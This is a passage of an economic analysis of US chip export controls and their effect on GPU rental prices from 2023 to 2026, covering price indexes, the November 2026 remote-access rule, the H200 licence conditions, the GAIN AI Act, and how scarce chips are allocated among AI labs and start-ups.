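The weights affect both an index's level and how far it moves. Suppose hyperscalers charge $10 an hour and neoclouds charge $6. An index that gives hyperscalers 60 percent of the weight is $8.40, and one that gives them 20 percent is $6.80. If neoclouds then cut their rates by 10 percent and hyperscalers don't change theirs, the first index falls by 3 percent and the second by 7 percent.

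Prices also depend on contract length and order size. In the second half of 2023, the SemiAnalysis composite price for the H100 was $6.62 an hour, but customers who signed for a year paid $2.65 to $3.30. Until late November 2026, SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips from its data centres around Memphis, charged $15 or more an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips and roughly $10 to $12 to its biggest customers.

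Most published compute prices leave out location, the detail that matters most for export controls. Platts, S&P Global's commodity-pricing arm, launched a set of explicitly US prices on 1 December. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) lists 16 daily prices, covering four Nvidia chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300) on demand and on terms that let the provider interrupt the job, each quoted per hour and per million tokens of model output. The series began twelve days after the remote-access rule took effect, so it has no earlier prices to compare with.

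Silicon Data publishes daily rental price indexes for the main Nvidia chips and one AMD chip, and sells a dataset of rental prices by country. Its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks what developers charge for model output.

Compilers of compute price indexes clean their data in ways that work better for benchmarking than for studying sudden events. SemiAnalysis rejects implausibly large jumps in hourly prices, temporarily carries forward a provider's last price when a reading is missing, and phases in new survey results gradually. CF Benchmarks (2026), which designed an H100 index for neoclouds in July, has similar rules for stale quotes and outliers. These rules stop one faulty data feed from moving the index, but they also delay and flatten a real price cut in the days after a new export rule, when an economist would want to see it.

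### Rates from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest public record of H100 prices. The contract prices below show the 25th to 75th percentile range from its surveys, for customers who paid a quarter of the cost in advance.

| Period | Composite index, $ an hour | One-year contract, $ an hour | Change in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Not published | 2.70–3.40 | Ban on A100 and H100 sales since October 2022 |
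| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 | November: ban extended to A800 and H800 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 | None |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 | December: controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 | April: licence requirement stops H20 sales |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 | None |
| December 2025 | 2.81 | 1.45–2.00 | Trump announces H200 sales to China |
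| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 | H200 rule in force since January |
| April 2026 | Not published | 2.10–2.70 | None |

From the second half of 2023 to late 2025, the composite fell by 57 percent and the midpoint of the one-year contracts fell by 42 percent. Much of this decline was ordinary ageing. Computing speed per dollar of chip price doubles about every two years, so the rent on an unchanged chip should halve over the same period if nothing else happens. Both falls are close to half, so they show no obvious effect from the controls.

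Rental rates then began to rise. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's founder recalled customers who had assumed compute would keep getting cheaper forever. By the time of the interview, on-demand rates at neoclouds had risen 15 to 20 percent since January 2026 for the B200, the H100 and even the A100, which dates from 2020. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contract prices rose by more than a third between November 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand H100s were sold out from February. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also by SemiAnalysis, describes clusters as hard to rent.

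Its own composite hardly moved in those months, at $2.80 in both November and March. This is probably partly because of the weight it gives hyperscalers, which change their rates less often than neoclouds do. The rest may be due to sold-out providers, which can leave old prices on their pages when they have nothing to rent. Anyone using only this series to test the H200 rule of January 2026 would have concluded that the rental market did not change that winter.

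Prices for newer chips rose much faster. Ornn's price for the B200 rose 114 percent, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, as the venture investor Tunguz noted at the time. The premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. Tunguz matched the jumps with the launch dates of new frontier models, which need a lot of memory to run. The match is suggestive at best, because labs now release models so often that some launch will fall near almost any jump. Still, demand of some kind is the only plausible reason for a price to double in weeks.

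B200 rental rates rose unevenly. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 rate peaked for the spring at $6.11 on 30 May and then fell. By late June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200 would reach that price again, but it did. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 57 percent in a year, from $4.59 to $7.21.

Prices for longer contracts rose less. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports Silicon Data figures showing that renting a B200 cost 28 percent more in November than in May on the spot market, 22 percent more on a 12-month contract and 14 percent more on a 24-month one. If all three prices had been the same in May, the 24-month rate would imply a second-year price only 6 percent above May's level. So customers and cloud companies already seemed to expect cheaper compute by late 2027, before anyone knew how the November rule would work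 out.

Compute rents rose while token prices fell, so the labs paid more for each hour of compute they rented at the going rate and earned less for each token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A discount of a few percent from export controls would have helped the labs, but it would have been small compared with either change.

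### Why before and after is the wrong comparison

H100 rates fell after Washington tightened the controls in November 2023 and April 2025, and rose after it loosened them in December 2025. This pattern looks like good evidence that restricting chip exports makes chips cheaper at home.

The composite fell by 28 percent in the two quarters after the controls changed in November 2023, and even the size of the fall looks consistent with the price formula. With factories full, a 28 percent fall in the formula corresponds to barring between 15 and 27 percent of demand. Nvidia attributed 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue to restricted destinations, which is within that range.

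The match is entirely or almost entirely a coincidence. Barring the H800 should have affected rental prices slowly, as extra H100s went into data centres over the following year. Meanwhile, Nvidia increased its output severalfold. The composite dropped by another 25 percent between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when the only important change to the controls was the one on memory. This drop was as large as the earlier one, so something other than the H800 ban was lowering prices.

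Loosening the controls could not have raised rental rates by causing a shortage in the US, because rates had begun to rise by January 2026 and hardly any H200s had gone to China by July. Cloud companies may have raised their rates because they expected H200s to go to China, but on-demand H100s had sold out by February, which is probably enough to explain the increase.

Four things get in the way of any such comparison:

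- The effect is small beside ordinary movements. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for compute, had the B300 rising by almost 5 percent a month on average in the year to October 2026. A control that lowers prices by 5 percent undoes one month of that.
- The controls have no clean starting date. Companies hear about a rule before officials publish it, and afterwards they have grace periods and unexpired contracts. Nvidia was already limiting the Chinese share of its overseas cloud partners' capacity in early November, before the rule that month came out.
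- Policy responds to the market. Because H200 licences depend on supply at home, exports should be easier when compute there is plentiful and cheap. That would make loose controls and low prices go together even if neither affected the other.
- The first and largest step has no "before". The October 2022 ban arrived when few H100s were on rent, and SemiAnalysis began its records in 2023.

Porteous avoided most of these problems in his work on maize by comparing prices on two sides of a border. The same comparison for compute requires a market that is unaffected by the export control but otherwise subject to the same influences. Almost no such market exists, because Nvidia sells the same chips to everyone, but November 2026 comes closer to providing one than any earlier episode.

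### November 2026

Earlier rules blocked chips that Nvidia had not yet made or delivered. The rule of 19 November affected accelerators already running in data centres in Asia, either rented to Chinese customers or intended for them, and another customer could rent those over a network the next day. If freed chips lower prices, they should do so fastest after this rule.

Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, said that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, drawing on Bloomberg). Liquid Compute's B300 rate fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. A year earlier it was $4.55. Jain expected further falls.

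Jain named neither the sellers nor the buyers, and his company makes its money by matching the two, so it has some incentive to tell buyers that lower prices are coming. Other compilers interpreted the month differently. Ornn called the dip a one-time decrease, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. All three could be right, since a single batch of capacity changing hands would lower the rate once without changing demand.

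SemiAnalysis told clients on 24 November that it was "starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown", and that it expected the rule to make more chips available in the United States as operators redirected them from Asia. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay that quotes this, lists many other things that were going on at the time.

**Rates were already falling.** Ornn's B300 price had dropped 24 percent since the middle of October, a month before the government announced the rule. Anticipation of the rule might explain some of the drop, given Nvidia's own limits on its partners, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

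SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, a drop of 20 to 35 percent. Most of its leases are short, so it had reason to fill its machines before the next generation of chips arrives. This explanation does not depend on China. The cut brought smaller customers down to about what Anthropic and Google already paid, so it changed nothing directly for the frontier labs.

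Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX then offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23 percent below the market rate of $6.53. Those chips provide only a twentieth of the computing performance that Chinese companies were renting abroad, but other renters can cite the public offer when they ask for a discount.

The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload capacity they had committed to but could not use.

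Financing became scarcer, with Phillips reporting rising borrowing costs and a sharp sell-off in AI shares. On 24 November, the day Liquid Compute recorded $7.19, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 6 percent and those of CoreWeave and Nebius by 11 percent. Tighter credit lowers rental rates in the short run because start-ups with less money rent fewer hours and indebted neoclouds cannot afford to leave machines idle. It may raise rates later, because neoclouds that cannot borrow build less. Growth in customers' spending was slowing too. An economist at Ramp, which handles corporate spending, told Phillips that it was slowing fastest among the heaviest users of AI.

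JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would grow 43 percent, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If customers and chip owners both expect that growth, customers will wait or sign for three months instead of a year, and owners will accept a lower rate now in exchange for a longer commitment.

Several of these causes may have influenced one another. SpaceX might have cut its price partly because it saw Asian capacity coming, and lenders were already wary of operators with Chinese tenants. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes a company with a data centre in Malaysia whose lenders delayed extending its loans after the rule. An operator in that position has to find American tenants quickly, at whatever rate they offer. The rule therefore caused some of the credit squeeze, but nobody has tried to estimate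 how much.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in these weeks, but waits for new hardware suggested the opposite. Stan, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, reports waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, which packages the same chips with Nvidia's own processors. A B300 ordered on the day of that report would arrive between late May and early September 2027.

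Long waits and falling rents can occur together because buyers are waiting for new chips, while rents depend on installed ones. A cloud company that can still make money at $7.19 an hour will keep waiting. The waits are evidence against a general glut, and they suggest that the rule had not yet shortened waits for any buyer. Yicai reports that Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If Nvidia sends those servers elsewhere, waits should fall in the first half of 2027, which would be a separate effect of the rule from the one on rents.

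In the week to 28 November, the first full week under the rule, the implied rental price of the B200 rose 4.7% while that of the B300 fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

| Chip | Rate on 28 November, $ an hour | Change in a week | B300's change minus this chip's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 10.85 | −5.7% | |
| B200 | 9.52 | +4.7% | −10.4 |
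| H200 | 6.88 | +14.7% | −20.4 |
| H100 | 2.95 | +2.1% | −7.8 |

The last column would measure the effect of the rule if the capacity freed in Asia was mostly B300s and the other three chips show what would have happened without the rule. But the estimate is 8, 10 or 20 percent depending on the comparison chip, and that spread is a good reason not to trust any of the three. Customers also switch between these chips, so a glut of B300s should lower B200 prices too.

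The EconoTimes figures also conflict with others for the same weeks. EconoTimes has the B300 at $10.85 four days after Liquid Compute had it at $7.19. It has the H200 up 14.7 percent in a week, while Parekh gives Ornn's H200 price as 16 percent below its recent peak. EconoTimes calls its prices "implied", which suggests that they were calculated rather than taken from recorded deals. It says expected B300 supply may explain the split but does not present this as confirmed.

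### What a 7 percent fall implies

The price formula can also run backwards, from a fall in the rate to the quantity of chips that would cause it. If installed machines are fully booked and freed chips add a fraction x to the capacity open to other customers, the new rate is the old one times (1 + x)^(−1/e), where e is again the elasticity of demand. Solving for x gives:

x = (old rate / new rate)^e − 1

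If the rule caused the whole fall in price from $7.72 to $7.19, it freed between 3.6 percent of the market (if e is 0.5) and 6.9 percent (if e is 0.94).

The number of chips this represents depends on the size of the market in which the freed chips compete. The broadest market is every accelerator in the world, roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by late November. That figure adds what IFP expected American designers to produce during 2026 to ChinaTalk's total of 20 million at the start of the year. A narrower market is commercial rental outside the frontier labs, for which King's upper limit is 9 million. The narrowest is the B300s available at short notice. There is no estimate of their number, so the last row of the table assumes 200,000 as an illustration. For comparison, Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad.

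| Market | Size, H100-equivalents | Freed capacity implied by the 7% fall | As a share of Chinese overseas rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 40 million | 1.4 to 2.8 million | 140 to 280% |
| Commercial rental, without frontier labs | 9 million | 0.3 to 0.6 million | 33 to 62% |
| Short-notice B300s (illustration) | 0.7 million | 26,000 to 49,000 | 3 to 5% |

The first row is impossible, since the rule cannot free more chips than Chinese companies were renting. The second is possible but unlikely within a week of the rule taking effect, because the 90-day grace period lets most existing Chinese tenants stay until mid-February 2027. It would require a third or more of them to have left by 24 November, or operators to have been holding a lot of empty capacity for new Chinese tenants.

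The third row, which corresponds to 7,000 to 14,000 B300s, fits the reports best, since the traders CNBC found in November were offering thousands. If so, the rule could have caused the whole 7 percent, but only in a thin market for machines at short notice. Frontier labs get most of their compute elsewhere.

Suppose instead that a quarter of Chinese overseas rental, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, had reached other customers by late November. That share is a guess, and probably a generous one. The added supply would lower the rate by 3 to 5 percent against a total of 9 million H100-equivalents, and by about 1 percent against 40 million. So the rule might explain most of Liquid Compute's 7 percent drop or hardly any of it.

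Ornn's larger fall, of 24 percent, implies that capacity grew by 15 to 29 percent. Even if the market was 9 million H100-equivalents, that is growth of 1.3 to 2.6 million, more than Chinese companies rented abroad in total. Most of the fall must therefore have had causes other than the rule.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the rate would have stayed at $7.72 without the rule. If the B300's rate had instead kept rising at its earlier pace, it would have reached about $8.00 by 24 November, the true gap would be 10 percent, and the freed capacity would have to be 50 percent larger. If SpaceX's cuts and the credit squeeze would have lowered the rate anyway, the rule caused less of the fall. The second assumption is the elasticity, e. Customers who expected cheaper chips soon may have been more willing than usual to delay renting, which would raise e and the number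 of chips needed to explain a given fall.

By the same arithmetic, if Chinese tenants had to give up all of their roughly 1 million H100-equivalents when the grace period ends and other customers took them, rates would be 3 to 5 percent lower across all accelerators, or 12 to 21 percent lower if only the commercial rental market absorbed the chips. The smaller estimate is the better guide to a full year, because hyperscalers can shift chips between their own products and their rental businesses. The larger one is closer to what a start-up might see for a few months. Licences would make both price drops smaller.

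### The comparison that would settle it

The remote-access rule should lower compute rents in America but raise them in China, where companies that lose access to machines in Johor have to look for others at home. Tighter credit, SpaceX's discounts and the chips due in 2027 should also lower American rents, but they should have little effect on Chinese rents or lower them too. A fall in American rents that coincides with a rise in Chinese ones would therefore be much better evidence of the rule's effect than a fall in American rents alone.

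Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) announced a daily index of compute rents in China, starting on 21 September, eight weeks before the rule. The index converts Nvidia and Huawei chips into H100 equivalents and includes value-added tax, so its level is hard to compare with American rates, but its movements could be compared. It doesn't yet cover the B300. Chinese rents had already been climbing for months, so a jump after 19 November would have to stand out from that climb.

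For the size of the effect on American rents, the best comparison group is probably AMD's accelerators rented in the United States. They share the credit squeeze, the sell-off and the demand for AI with Nvidia's chips, while Chinese companies seem to have trained their leading models abroad mainly on Nvidia. Economists call the method difference in differences:

effect = (change in Nvidia rates) − (change in AMD rates)

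If B300 rents fell by 7 percent and those of a comparable AMD chip fell by 4 percent over the same weeks, the estimated effect would be a drop of 3 percentage points. This would understate the effect, because some customers would leave AMD for the cheaper Nvidia chips, lowering AMD's rates too. The comparison also requires checking that the two rents moved together in the months before October. Silicon Data publishes a daily index for AMD's MI300X, but that chip is older. SemiAnalysis surveys contract prices for the MI355, which is closer to the B300.

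Published averages will not be enough, because the mix of deals behind them changes from week to week. Records of individual rentals are needed, each giving the chip, the signing date, the start date, the length, the number of chips, the country of the data centre and the country of the tenant's headquarters. Ornn and Silicon Data both record prices by place, but neither advertises data on the tenant's nationality. That data would show how many hours moved from Chinese to American customers, replacing the guess of a quarter with a count. The operators know their tenants' nationality, and the Bureau of Industry and Security should learn much of it from licence applications.

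The grace period ends on 17 February 2027. By then researchers could have three months of prices for both groups of chips, collected before most of the capacity becomes available. Everyone in the market knows the date, so some of the fall in prices will probably come early, and comparing January with March would miss that part. October would be a better baseline, but B300 rates were already falling by then.

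## Rules that put domestic buyers first

A ban on chip sales to China helps American buyers only as a by-product. Since 2025, Congress and the Commerce Department have also drafted rules to help them directly by making chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Unlike a ban, such a rule ranks buyers without excluding any of them.

Suppose Nvidia charges everyone its list price, makes 100 servers a month and has orders for 600, of which 100 are for Chinese companies. An American company at the end of the queue waits six months. If the Chinese orders are filled after its own, it waits five months and pays the same price. A ban on sales to China would also shorten its wait by one month.

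Once the queue is gone, a ban would force Nvidia to lower its price or make fewer servers, whereas a priority rule lets it sell the spare servers to China, so foreign demand still supports the American price. If Nvidia charged as much as buyers were willing to pay, there would be no queue, and the right to go first would be worth nothing. A priority rule therefore works like a ban during a shortage, when it can lower rental rates slightly because American data centres receive their chips sooner. At other times it does very little.

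### The conditions on H200 sales

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China is the only rule in force that gives domestic buyers priority. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case only if the exporter certifies several things about American supply. Otherwise it applies a presumption of denial.

The exporter must show that the United States has enough of the chip, and must not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an American one. The ban on delays covers existing and new American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so a late B300 would count against an H200 sale. But the rule allows for "normal lead times" without defining them. Buyers of B300s were waiting 26 to 40 weeks in November 2026. If every customer waits that long, officials could treat the wait as normal and conclude that no American order is late.

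To check this condition, officials would need the order and delivery dates of American customers before and after shipments to China. Nvidia has those records, and the bureau may confirm certifications by any method. But the rule gives American buyers no way to object, and the records would not include a start-up that gave up when a dealer told it chips were sold out.

The exporter must also certify that chips for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is the hardest condition to check, because nobody can observe what TSMC would have made instead. The certification also leaves out memory, which is probably scarcer than wafers and does not come from foundries. The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong contain as many processor dies as about 300,000 B300s, so either Nvidia had capacity with no better use or the certification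 did not prevent a diversion. Nvidia could also have built the stock before applying for licences, and then truthfully said that exporting finished chips would not delay anyone's orders.

The volume cap is easier to verify because it is a count. The total computing performance of the H200s an exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 1 million H200s, Nvidia may send a total of 500,000 to China. Both totals run from the chip's American launch, so the cap alone would not stop Nvidia from sending a whole month's output to China while Americans waited.

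Smuggling also weakens the cap. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say they believe the United States is the largest source of Nvidia chips re-exported to China. An H200 that a smuggler buys by posing as an American user would raise the legal allowance by half a chip.

The only independent check the rule requires is a US laboratory's test of a sample from each shipment, which confirms the chip's speed, memory and connections but does not assess American supply. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling in total, or 17 minutes each. Collecting the supporting data may take longer, but the estimate suggests that officials did not expect a detailed study of TSMC's production plans.

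The rule makes the 25 percent duty easy to collect, though the duty is not in its text. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and the testing must take place there, so an H200 made in Taiwan must pass through US customs on its way to China.

The duty works like an export tax, so it favours domestic buyers while factories are full, without anyone having to check the order queue. American buyers don't pay it. If Nvidia passed it on in full, the Chinese price would rise by a third, for example from $15,000 to $20,000. Nvidia's below-average margin on these sales suggests that it absorbed some of the duty, although the H200 may just be less profitable than newer chips.

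### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had considered a stricter version of the same idea. On 2 September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as printed in the Congressional Record, would have required a chipmaker that wanted to sell to an arms-embargoed country to first publish the price and quantity, and give Americans at least 15 business days to claim some or all of the chips at the price offered to the foreign buyer.

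The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests, that it could not foresee the export causing one, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms. The thresholds were low enough to cover the H20.

A later standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), had six sponsors, three from each party, and defined its terms more precisely. A request counted towards the backlog only if the buyer had documented its quantity, price and delivery time, and the seller could not meet it within standard lead times. Sellers no longer had to publish prices. The bill also excluded chips not meant for data centres and chips a company makes only for its own use. The table compares it with the H200 rule.

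| Condition | H200 rule (January 2026) | GAIN AI Act (standalone bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to American buyers first | Not required | Public notice, at least 15 business days |
| American orders that count | Any order for the exporter's advanced chips | Documented requests for the same chip or a comparable one that uses similar production or supply |
| Production | No diversion of foundry capacity | No foreseeable cut in critical production capacity for American buyers within 12 months |
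| Volume | At most half of American shipments since launch | No cap |
| Price | 25% duty, imposed separately | No better prices or terms for foreign buyers |

A seller can meet the condition on prices without making chips cheaper for Americans, by raising its foreign price or leaving the foreign market. The seller in the earlier example had a unit cost of $20 and two groups of customers. Suppose now that the group willing to pay more is at home, and the seller charges $130 at home and $60 abroad. If it may not charge less abroad, its best single price for both groups is about $83, which earns it $6,017. Keeping the home price at $130 and giving up the foreign market earns $6,050, so it does that and home buyers save nothing. The two profits are close, and the seller would choose the lower price if the foreign market were somewhat larger.

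The standalone bill would have made it hard for Nvidia to sell data-centre chips to China in 2026. It required sellers to consider what they tell investors, and in August Nvidia told investors that supply would limit its sales until at least January 2028. The H200 and the B300 share much of their supply chain, so unmet orders for one would probably have blocked exports of the other. Nvidia's best defence would have been that long waits had become standard.

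The bill set no order of priority among American buyers and barred federal officials from setting one, which left that decision to the seller.

The Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN AI Act in it on 9 October 2025, but the House version had no equivalent. A draft from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) later that month required sellers to certify only that Americans had had the right of first refusal. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had by then urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and the final defence bill left it out. The H200 rule that followed in January adopted weaker versions of the GAIN AI Act's tests for backlogs and lost capacity.

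No successor that ranks domestic buyers first seems to be close to passing in December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three other chip bills to the new defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks also sponsors, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where chips go, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. As Faisal describes them, none of the three gives American buyers first claim on chips. If they pass, American buyers of Blackwell chips will be in much the same position as now, because the Commerce Department already presumes that it will refuse licences to sell those chips to China.

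### Whether American buyers faced a shortage

The senators backing the GAIN AI Act mainly argued that demand far exceeded supply, so Americans, including start-ups and universities, waited many months for the latest chips. They also argued that chips made for China used capacity that would otherwise have served American buyers.

Opponents mostly disputed the first premise. In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), trade lawyer Thomas Howell agreed with Nvidia that there was no shortage. He cited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Gregory Allen of CSIS disagreed. He told Transformer, in *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, that Nvidia had had more willing buyers than chips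 since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere.

Nvidia's statements were inconsistent. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "everything is sold out", and the company later explained the remark by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued that long waits may be normal for such complicated products. No major frontier lab published a formal position on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, told Transformer that labs feared Nvidia would move them to the back of the line, which would matter little if Nvidia had enough chips for everyone.

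The opponents were partly right in 2025, when H100 rental rates were still falling, although Blackwell chips were already scarce.

The claim that there was no shortage failed as a forecast. On-demand H100s sold out in February 2026, seven months after Kratsios spoke, and CSIS itself scheduled a discussion of the "memory chip crunch" for 20 November 2026.

The senators' second premise held up less well than the first. The shortage began when Nvidia was selling very little to China, and even in the best quarter for H200 sales to China, giving all of those chips to Americans would have shortened the queue only slightly. The strongest argument for the GAIN AI Act is based on the stock of H200s in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had expected to have to offer them to Americans first, it might have built fewer H200s and more B300s.

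Priority in buying chips may also have been of little use to start-ups. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* argues that most of them cannot buy the chips however long they wait, because the hardware is too expensive and the hyperscalers take most of it. A right to buy a half-million-dollar server helps a company that rents by the hour only if it lowers rental rates. The standalone bill let Americans claim a small part of an order, which might have helped a university, but they had to take "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days.

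The American Action Forum and Howell also warned that paperwork would slow deliveries to Americans. The standalone bill required the new licence only for exports to countries of concern, so American orders would not have needed one. Deliveries could still have been delayed if sellers held finished chips during the notice period. The American Action Forum's concern about chips for gaming consoles no longer applied once the bill excluded products not meant for data centres.

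### The exemption for American companies abroad

The November 2026 rule also puts American buyers first, based on their nationality rather than their location. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts buyers from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. Amazon or Google can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian company building there cannot.

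If the local company's building is ready but the licence takes three months, the company loses about 2,190 hours of rental per chip. At $7.19 an hour for a B300, that is almost $16,000, or more than a fifth of what the chip costs as part of a server. Customers who need compute now will probably go to the American company, and may stay there.

Local operators were in trouble within days of the announcement. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that one Malaysian company's shares fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who expects that projects without a clear way to comply will struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be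 built. That is one anonymous person's guess, and some of the loss would come from the limits on Chinese customers, which also apply to American operators.

The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies a similar advantage on stricter terms. Its standalone version would have let "trusted" American companies ship chips to most countries without certain licences. To qualify, they would have had to keep most of their computing performance in the United States, limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10 percent, and accept yearly audits or attestations. The November exemption, by contrast, depends mainly on where the parent company has its headquarters.

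Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 1 December that his country would accept an American condition that chips made there by US companies go only to the United States, but would refuse similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia needed American investment and mentioned a $15 billion Google project. The condition covers chips leaving Malaysia, whereas the November rule covers chips going in.

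The exemption changes who collects the rent on a B300 in Johor, but it has little effect on prices in America because the chip uses the same scarce production whether Amazon or a local company owns it. American labs may still gain if their cloud providers can serve Asian users from Johor and free machines in Virginia or Texas, but only if the labs are willing to keep copies of their models in Malaysia.

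## Which buyers get the extra chips, and what that does to lab concentration

None of the export rules in force gives one American buyer priority over another. If a control frees 10,000 accelerators, Nvidia chooses who can buy them, and the cloud companies that buy them choose who can rent them.

### How sellers choose among buyers

Nvidia does not publish how it divides scarce chips, and the buyer who gets the most chips overall may not get any extra ones. Suppose a hyperscaler orders 80, a neocloud orders 40 and a group of universities orders 30, but Nvidia can make only 100. If it serves the largest orders first, the hyperscaler gets 80, the neocloud 20 and the universities none. Ten extra chips would then all go to the neocloud, because the hyperscaler's order is already filled and the universities are served last. If Nvidia instead fills the same fraction of every order, about five of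 the extra ten go to the hyperscaler, three to the neocloud and two to the universities.

Existing sales give a rough guide to the second case. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024. The parts in the 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong would have made about 300,000 B300s. If Nvidia had sold those in its usual proportions, about 150,000 would have gone to those four or five customers.

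Long commitments favour large buyers because Nvidia and the cloud companies plan years ahead. In September 2026, Parekh put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. By late October, Anthropic had about $800 billion in contracts for GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips), according to its stock-market filing, as covered in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). No start-up can commit to that much, and a supplier that has booked factory space for such contracts will usually fill them first.

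Customers often have to pay part of the price in advance, and SemiAnalysis assumes a quarter in its contract surveys. At that rate, a start-up renting 1,000 B300s for a year at $7.19 per chip-hour would need almost $16 million of the $63 million total up front. Buyers who can commit for longer also pay less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, because of multi-year discounts and the cheaper chips that Amazon and Google design. One-year H100 rentals were somewhat more expensive, although their price fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024.

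Nvidia also finances some of its customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed at the same time to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia gains when a lab it partly owns grows, so it has a motive to deliver that lab's chips early, though nobody seems to have shown that it does so.

Nvidia's financing sometimes helps smaller companies too. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia began offering AI cloud companies credit support in return for a share of revenue, which gave start-ups access to GPUs they could not afford before. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do this, since it would rather not depend on Google and Amazon, which are large customers but also design rival chips.

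Extra chips also need a building with power, and large buyers are more likely to have one ready. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Companies growing that fast nearly always have a new hall about to open. An unexpected batch of 10,000 B300s needs about 20 megawatts, a small part of the capacity of one of their sites. A university machine room with 1 megawatt could hold only 500 of them.

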